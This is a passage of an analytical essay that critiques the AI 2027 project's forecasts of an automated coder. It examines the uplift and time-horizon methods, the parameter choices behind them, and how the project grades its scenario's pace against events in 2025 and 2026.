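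The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the level for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Raising the target to 32, the median from the project's full model, adds about four months. The target matters far less here than for time horizons, where targets of 1.5 months and 10 years are more than six doublings apart.

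Much of the uncertainty now comes from the starting level. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study of developers, as roughly a lower bound, and a survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. The same calculation gives 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4. Anthropic's surveys are also the main evidence for the doubling time, but the earlier one reported the median for 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, so the two surveys are not closely comparable.

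The full model also has a hand-set ceiling, this time above 100 percent, on the logistic curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate. The project explains that a ceiling of exactly 100 percent would be unrealistic because people would always remain better at some tasks. That may be right, but a ceiling above 100 percent guarantees that AI in the model eventually automates every coding task, just as the ceiling of 2.0 guaranteed the outcome for RE-Bench.

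Kokotajlo finds it striking that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave almost the same date, which makes him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and put them into the same larger model. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own values.

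Overall, the August forecasts were slightly earlier than the April ones. They are now explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible, so a delay caused by regulation would not count against them.

### Grading the scenario against events

The project also compares the pace of actual events with the pace in the scenario. It estimates that the world moved about 65 percent as fast as *AI 2027* in 2025. The August 2026 update gives 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and how they are combined, and Kokotajlo uses 75 percent.

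The comparison covers more than capabilities. The scenario was about right in predicting that Chinese AI would be roughly six months behind the leading American company. It wrongly predicted that China's government would be merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and it overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

The project converts a pace into a date by dividing the time the scenario takes by that pace. The scenario takes about 1.75 years to reach an automated coder. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, it would take 2.33 years, until mid-2027, and at 65 percent it would take until around the start of 2028. This assumes that events will follow the same stages in the same order, only more slowly. Since any pace above zero eventually leads to an automated coder, the calculation can't provide evidence that one will arrive.

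It is also weak evidence of whether growth is accelerating. The last column below shows the pace someone would calculate if horizons followed the model's exponential but were graded against its superexponential, again leaving out the research speed-up.

| Months after April 2025 | Exponential | Superexponential | Calculated pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours | 92 percent |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 4.5 hours | 88 percent |
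| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours | 81 percent |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years | 71 percent |

After 16 months, in August 2026, the grader would report that events were 88 percent on schedule and would expect the horizon to become infinite about six months late, even though it never does on the exponential curve. The measured horizons couldn't have shown which curve was right by then either. Ten months in, in February 2026, the exponential gives a horizon of 70 minutes and the superexponential gives 78. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, but METR's margin of error is far wider than the gap between the curves.

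A series of grades would be more informative than a single grade, because in this example the pace keeps falling. The project's published figure, however, rose from 65 to 75 percent. That is mildly encouraging for the scenario, but between the two figures the project removed some older predictions from the comparison and changed how it graded others.

Even a good record of forecasting near-term capabilities would not settle when an automated coder will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will match human abilities, because some think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards that goal. It gives the disagreement between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize as an example.
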